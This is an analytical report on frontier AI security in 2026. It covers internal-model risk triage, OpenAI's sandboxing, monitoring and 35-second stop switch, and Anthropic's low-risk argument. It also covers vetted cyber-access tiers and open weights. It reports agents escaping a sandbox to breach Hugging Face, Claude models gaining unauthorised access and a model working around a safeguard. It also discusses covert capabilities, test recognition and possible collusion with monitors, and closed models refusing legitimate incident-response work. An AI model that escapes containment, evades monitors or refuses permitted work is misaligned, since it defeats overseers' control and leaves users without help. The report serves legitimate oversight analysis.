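*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Mythos Preview appeared, proposes "differential security". A developer would identify every internal model that is riskier than its leading public model and protect those models more strongly by default, at least against OC4 attackers, a class that includes many intelligence agencies. The essay puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, a level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Raising security above that level for only the riskiest models would cost less than doing so for every model, and would let a company try out strict security on a small scale.

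The first step is an inventory, which should include several kinds of model that a company might never think of as products.

| Kind of internal model | Purpose | Possible extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure models | Internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models | Access to sensitive systems, with no planned release to prompt testing |
| Helpful-only versions | Safety tests that measure everything a model can do | Willingness to answer harmful requests |
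| "Model organisms" | Research on bad behaviour that the developer has trained in deliberately | Cheating, deception or hidden abilities |
| Specialised versions | Sensitive work by vetted users, such as cyber defence | Greater skill, fewer refusals, or both |
| Maliciously fine-tuned versions | Estimating the worst that someone could make of a model | Training aimed at dangerous abilities |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the public inventory of models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) as an example. The inventory appears to group models under their commercial names, so a risky variant of Claude Opus 4.6 would share an entry with the version on sale. An outsider could not tell from such a list which variants need more protection.

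The next step is triage, an automated check that decides which models need a full risk assessment. Existing policies can miss some models that need one. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached a "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A variant built for a small safety study may never undergo the tests that would show it meets either condition. Another variant may fall short of Critical and still be more dangerous than any model on sale.

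Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier in this report, has released it. The company also keeps a helpful-only version for 12 researchers, who measure how far it could assist with biological weapons. In the triage check, the company asks whether this version could be riskier than the public one. It could, because it no longer refuses, so the company carries out a full assessment.

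The assessors first note that the modified Heron has the same knowledge as the ordinary one but not its refusals. They then consider what it can access. This version runs on test servers and cannot reach the training code or the internet, so it would be badly placed to sabotage research, even if removing the refusals had changed its behaviour in other ways.

Guarding the helpful-only weights at SL4 while ordinary Heron stays at SL3 would gain little, since a thief would take the ordinary weights, which are easier to steal, and could retrain them to stop refusing. Stealing the helpful-only weights would only save the thief that retraining. Differential security works better against theft when the special version has abilities that a thief could not cheaply recreate, as an unreleased successor might.

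The larger risk is that someone gains access to the running model through one of the 12 accounts. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a similar incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The company should therefore concentrate on the accounts for this version of Heron. It could approve each researcher by name, log every request and delete the version when the study ends. If the team later wants the model to run experiments on the training cluster, the model will need access to the cluster and the company will have to assess it again.

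A company with hundreds of model variants may want to use AI to triage them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the model doing the assessment might collude with the models under review. Having humans independently check a sample would give some protection, but it would bring back some of the work that automation was meant to save.

### How OpenAI's protections change by stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to enter the next stage. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone.

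This approach now combines several protections. Sandboxing limits what a model can reach by confining it to isolated computers. Monitoring alerts people while they can still intervene. Alignment training makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful, and system-level controls restrict what it can do once it has real work and permissions.

OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment during research, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring then. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and barriers isolate both the individual model and the entire computing cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that the attackers are about as capable as the models being contained.

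IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account, says that in internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, particularly to stop data from being sent to unauthorised destinations. External deployment brings many more users and unfamiliar computers, but the customer's version does not come with access to OpenAI's research systems.

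The shift makes sense, because an engineer can't use a model that has no access to anything. But it means OpenAI depends most on the model's good behaviour once the model can reach the company's own code and messages. Differential security would add a useful restriction, since a model that has passed its safety review may still not need all the access its user has.

### Who may stop a run, and how quickly

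Senior people decide whether a model may advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A run already under way needs a faster procedure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is sensible when a missed attack could do far more harm than losing an afternoon to a mistaken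 pause.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the stop function. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identity number, and the system that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can cancel that permission, and the model's output then stops within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If the Control Room system itself fails, all the models that depend on it stop.

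OpenAI put the off switch in the shared system that runs models because research programs change constantly and their owners might not all build a reliable one. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room. But stopping a model's output does not undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the surrounding research program may also keep running, though it can get nothing more from the model.

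If every step took its full time, a model would stop about an hour after the monitoring system first detected the activity. That is soon enough to interrupt a slow theft, since a thief copying 10 megabytes a second would have taken less than 4% of a 1-terabyte model by then. But an hour is far too long to prevent the leak of a password or a research idea, which can be sent in one short message. Stopping the model faster helps little with such leaks unless the alert and the human decision also become faster.

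OpenAI tested its new monitoring on recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to respond, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

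CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, no count of how often anyone has used it and no figures for false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a team that has to prove each alarm false within half an hour will come to resent the rule if most alarms are trivial.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, so a job that runs its models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring cannot be calculated. The stricter requirements also delayed research. In August, many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities,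 were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

OpenAI's account describes how the company contains its models, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how much risk remains. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The concern is that a model with powerful access might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The report lists eight ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models or escaping with its own weights.

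Anthropic broadly breaks the risk into factors: how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely safeguards are to fail. "Misalignment" here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The risk is low if any one factor is low enough, so Anthropic relies on different factors for different kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's main reasons for calling the risk low |
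|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist; safeguards would be somewhat likely to help |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Deliberately planted by a person or a model | Hard to do without detection, and few would have a motive |

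Nearly all of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to judge them. If models cannot hide what they do, finding no serious sabotage is good evidence that there is none.

A clean result from checks for harmful tendencies is less reassuring if a model can hide them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden harmful tendency, and that a harmless model always passes the checks. If the checks would expose a harmful model nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If a harmful model can hide well enough that the checks would expose it only one time in ten, the same result lowers the suspicion only to about 9%.

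Anthropic also argues that its newer Claude models probably have no severe, pervasive misalignment because earlier models, trained similarly, showed none. This argument is reasonable for a small step in capability, but it is weaker if abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges.

Anthropic also argues that most sabotage would take repeated attempts, some of them where monitors are watching. Even monitors that miss most attempts would probably detect at least one, unless all the attempts exploit the same blind spot. This argument is weaker for a model escaping with its weights, because a single success may be irreversible, so Anthropic addresses that risk separately.

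Anthropic has been wrong before about what it was monitoring. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian account of the August report, describes a setting that switched off the biological-weapons filters and the logs on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The fault lasted 11 months and affected 133 million conversations. Anthropic later had a model search them, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious. The company found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely. The failure concerned misuse by people, not sabotage by a model, but the argument about repeated attempts also depends on a correct list of what is being monitored, which Anthropic lacked here.

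Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its models has risen. In April 2026, it called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, it rated the risk from high-stakes misalignment "low". The August report covers the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That explanation weakens the claim that known misalignment will do little harm, though the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse.

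### The developer checks itself

OpenAI and Anthropic each design the safeguards, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Both also lose money if they decide the results aren't. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the company's August report. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A model's review of the case for its own safety can't count as independent assurance, but this one found faults that a reader of the public version would have missed.

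In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its argument but could not discover, for example, that a log was missing. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

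In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access as "embedded assessors". One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the claims Apollo will examine, including whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The second question bears directly on Anthropic's assumption about its own models' covert capabilities.

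The terms limit what assessors can see and publish. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The arrangement still clearly improves on reading a finished report, because assessors can run their own tests on unreleased models.

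### Models that become harder to read

Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. OpenAI calls this monitorability, and acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, the model openly wrote that it was working around a safeguard. This openness is somewhat reassuring, but further training could remove it, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to omit anything that looks harmful.

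Tests have a related weakness. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned that models recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and may also understand their oversight better. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, so it might notice a decline. It is less clear what OpenAI would do about a large decline, since the model might be more useful in every other respect. Sandboxing and narrow permissions do not depend on researchers being able to understand the model, so there is good reason to keep them in internal deployment even when alignment tests go well.

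### Friction for safety researchers

Strict controls slow safety research. Developers make helpful-only versions, model organisms and maliciously fine-tuned versions largely for that research, so differential security would put some of its heaviest burdens on safety teams. A researcher who has to wait weeks for permission to study deception in a model may choose an easier subject.

Commercial pressure discourages such precautions. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Indian Express, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI has since shifted somewhat towards security, and one person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

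*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff before imposing new controls and designing them around staff's work, because a scheme that ignores the burden on staff is likely to stall. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure systems first, and has been adjusting its monitoring of long-running models to interrupt them less often. Sorting models by risk can also help. A small model trained to cheat, with no network access and no unusual skills, needs good isolation but hardly needs protection against a foreign intelligence service, so its researchers should not have to work under controls designed for that threat.

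## Giving powerful capabilities only to vetted users

### Why defenders should go first

A developer that sells access to a model has to decide what each customer may do with it. This is difficult for hacking ability, because a company checking its own program for flaws may send the same request as a criminal looking for a way in. A filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell them apart. Vetting users also gives the developer information about who is asking and why.

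Limiting access to vetted users also lets a developer choose who gets a new ability first. If software makers have it before attackers do, they can find the flaws in their products and send out corrected code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes this argument. It introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon.

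A patch also protects people who never had access to the model. A rural clinic that installs an update from Microsoft benefits from the flaws Microsoft's engineers found with the model, so it makes sense to give access first to the makers of widely used software. But this works only if the makers fix the flaws, and their customers install the fixes, before attackers can exploit them. The approved users also have to keep the model away from everyone else.

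The argument for a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but protection against a new pathogen may depend on a vaccine that takes months to develop and distribute. OpenAI also restricts its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved users. Vetting can still let legitimate scientists use such a model while keeping it from others, even if it gives defenders little extra time to prepare.

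### From Glasswing to Astra

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

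Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wrote in its May update on the scheme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. By then it had also started a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards for security professionals using its public models.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. A week later, it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public, nine weeks after the first partners got access to a model of that class. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. From then on, Anthropic was restricting particular functions as well as whole models.

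OpenAI also divides access by function. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, it lets approved people use GPT-5.5 for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refuses fewer requests and is for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems, so OpenAI does stronger checks on its users. The Hacker News (2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme as another way for defenders to use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

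OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, while ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). If that gap is typical, the two models differ more in which requests they refuse than in capability. Refusals and account checks would then matter a great deal, because the public already has access to a model with nearly the same skill.

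In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full functions and planned to widen access through Daybreak.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three tiers. Every tier includes its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but each relaxes the safeguards by a different amount. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

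| Tier | Who may apply | What they may do | Limits and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Investigate incidents, analyse malware, confirm vulnerabilities | No default limit on users; decision within about two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with offensive testing teams, including testing firms and government teams | Attack systems with the owner's permission, imitate real attackers, develop exploits | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
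| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers | Test critical infrastructure and research the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; joint review with the American government, with no set target |

People outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. Individuals who want Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number.

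A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its standing, such as professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without such evidence can qualify if they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and can show recent work.

Applicants must attest that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, they need multifactor authentication and must replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. The other tiers also require background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An attestation is weaker than an inspection, but Anthropic's software enforces some rules. For instance, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it complies.

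Every tier prohibits some work, including mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* adds that Red Team users are still blocked in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. No tier relaxes the safeguards on biology.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Some customers will dislike this because the data may describe flaws they have not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Organisations already exempt from retention can use the programme for internal work without having their data retained. Anthropic is less likely to notice misuse by these organisations, so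 it relies more on having vetted them well.

Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, who may receive its finished work but may not send their own requests to the model. If they could, a single approved firm could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model with relaxed safeguards.

### What a 50-trial test showed

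Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage hacking operation. At each level of access, the model attempted ten challenges five times each, for a total of 50 trials. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

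The safeguards would stop an unapproved user who openly asked for one of these operations, and would usually stop a Defense user. Opus 5.5 completed most of the challenges with Red Team Access, so the failures in the other tiers came from the safeguards and not from a lack of skill. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% it achieved with Red Team Access.

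That last comparison means the safeguards did not hinder a Red Team user on this benchmark. Protection against an impostor or a dishonest employee in that tier therefore comes from vetting, monitoring and the few remaining blocks on extreme actions. The test measured none of these, because it took the user's tier as given.

The 50 trials also covered only ten challenges, with five attempts at each, so they provide less evidence than 50 separate challenges would. If all 50 trials were independent, having no successes would be good evidence that the true success rate without approval is below about 6%. If the five attempts at a challenge always turn out the same way, it would be good evidence only that the rate is below about 26%. The four successes with Defense Access might also all come from one challenge that resembled ordinary defensive work.

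CyScenarioBench tests hacking skill, so it reveals little about a patient attacker who disguises requests as routine work or spreads them over several accounts. An operation that the safeguards stopped halfway might already have done some damage. The trials also don't measure how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still get refusals for permitted tasks. If that happens often, defenders will switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

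### How many flaws have people fixed?

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic. The company's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. People had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical severity.

The partners' figure comes from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. It extrapolated this from the partners who replied, and they may have found more than those who did not reply.

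Fewer than half of the reports included the number of flaws fixed. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, a news report from the Italian outlet Punto Informatico, gives a total of more than 9,300 patches. That is about 7% of the combined total of flaws, but it probably understates the repairs, since many partners gave no figure and others were still working on theirs. The evidence is better for a few companies. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

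Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely, because Anthropic publishes a running count. It includes findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
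| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%. Anthropic said then that many reports were still new and that it had probably missed some patches in its count, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses using one of Anthropic's public models to repair their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

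Critics think the results are worse than these figures suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reported the September check, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and Anthropic's summary count showed 421. The summary count has since risen to 629. Repairs have not stalled on that measure, but outsiders can't check it against the ledger while the two differ so widely.

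Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the figures. The ledger covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, so it would not include a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found in its own product and quietly fixed.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic's figures imply that 94% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. That figure counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It excludes most of the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which no outside firm had reviewed.

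Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. He examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. One project isn't enough to establish the overall error rate, but each false report takes time a maintainer could spend on repairs.

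The models also exaggerate how serious the flaws are, so a long list of supposedly urgent ones doesn't help a maintainer decide what to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is a weaker criticism, because the scheme is meant to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them. The shortage of repairs is more worrying, because attackers can still find an unrepaired flaw independently and exploit it. The defenders' head start therefore helps little until someone patches the flaw. Anthropic could do more for security by paying for repairs than by finding more flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of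 Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, which the company announced in August.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to relying on Anthropic's word at all. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that the company had released too little detail, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about the lack of detail was fair at the time, because for many findings Anthropic had published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Withholding the details protects users from attack, but outsiders can't judge a flaw until it is public.

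His claim about the model is harder to accept in full. Mozilla's results suggest a large improvement over an earlier Claude model, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Neither result rules out a rival model that could do the same, and restricting one model would delay attackers less if they had another that was equally capable.

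### The contractor breach

An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, so it did not need to steal the model's weights or break its filters. Vetted access failed in its first month, when Anthropic was relying on a restricted list of users because it considered its other safeguards too weak.

The failure was less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled and Anthropic could withdraw access. But vetting an organisation does not control who uses its account. An approved company may have careless staff, suppliers of its own and former employees whose passwords still work.

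The risk grows with the number of participants. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance of at least one breach is then about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The number of participants in Glasswing grew by roughly that much in its first two months.

The October rules would make a similar breach harder, at least in the upper tiers. Users there must work from company accounts on devices that their organisation controls, and outside testing firms must apply in their own name instead of using a client's access. Retained data should help Anthropic trace misuse afterwards, unless its logging fails again, as it did for 11 months on platforms that contractors used.

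### Small defenders and other countries

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a major attack on any one of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to choose the first 50, since their patches protect everyone who uses their products. But it does little for a town that runs its water system on old, custom-built software, because none of the partners will look for flaws in that software.

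The Defense tier answers much of this objection. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among those that may qualify, whatever their size. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply too. But besides getting permission to use the model, a small hospital has to pay for a subscription, run the required account controls and employ someone who can act on the findings. Independent testers who attack systems for a living still cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, because only organisations may apply.

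Access has spread more slowly between countries. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* says the June expansion covered more than 15 countries and repeats a partial list from the Financial Times. The list, which Anthropic declined to confirm, includes Australia, Japan, India and much of western Europe, but no country in Africa or Latin America. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

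When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it said it intended to include overseas organisations in later ones too. But it had presented Glasswing partly as a matter of national security for democratic countries, and it wanted the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. People who share that aim may think the uneven access is justified. Uneven access still means that when attackers eventually obtain similar models, defenders elsewhere will be waiting for patches from foreign companies, and their own software will not have been examined.

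Admitting more defenders would reduce this unfairness but create more accounts that could leak. The tiers are a reasonable compromise because they give many people the abilities that are hardest to misuse and limit the rest to a few. The 50-trial test gives this design limited support, since Defense Access still prevented most complete attacks.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios describes the trusted-access programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, which gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, while deciding which other firms may build products on its less restricted models, so a rejected competitor has reason to doubt the decision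 even if Anthropic made it honestly.

Anthropic's published criteria make arbitrary decisions easier to spot, and applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait for a higher one. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

Anthropic and the American government jointly review each applicant for the Specialized tier. The government's involvement adds public authority and probably knowledge that a company lacks. It also means that a European grid operator seeking this access for its testers needs a review involving a foreign government, which has separately directed Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

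When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run such work. Six months later, Anthropic itself still decided who got into the combined programme. An independent body would have no product to sell and could hear appeals, but it would need developers' cooperation to grant access to their models.

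## Publishing weights so that defenders share the capability

Vetted access lets a company, sometimes together with a government, decide who may use the best tools. Publishing a model's weights removes that control. Supporters expect this to strengthen defenders and make the AI industry less fragile. Opponents expect it to strengthen attackers as well, and nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

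### The case for open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July, sets out the case. AI News (2026) counted two dozen signatories that day, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 70 companies, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, but Google, Amazon, Nvidia and eventually OpenAI did. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, also signed.

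The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and rehearse their responses. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws at once, and each can adapt a model to its own systems without sending its data elsewhere. They also argue that keeping a model closed is not enough to make it safe, because people can still breach or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most organisations depend on a few closed models, each model is a single point of failure, and the companies that own them gain a great deal of power.

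Some events support the case for publishing weights. Anthropic ran contractor platforms without its biological-weapons filters for 11 months, and its customers had no way of noticing. The American government has also directed Anthropic to suspend access to a model, and the government could not have switched off a copy on a hospital's own server as easily.

Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend. Their weakest argument is the comparison with open-source software, which they say became more secure because many people could examine it. People can't inspect weights line by line as they can source code, and developers of open-weight models seldom disclose the training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop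 and thought the opposite at least as likely. Still, open weights let outside researchers study a fixed copy that the developer cannot change or withdraw.

The argument about power is stronger outside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance. A country without such chips cannot train a leading model, but it can run a smaller published one on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs.

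Gomes predicts that if governments restrict open weights without offering supervised alternatives, people will turn to unapproved tools, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. People do evade restrictions, but they cannot download weights that nobody has published or stolen, so withholding a dangerous model may still work. Gomes's argument is stronger when a developer in another country publishes a similar model anyway.

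### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face needed an open model in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first sent this material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

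The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model before an incident.

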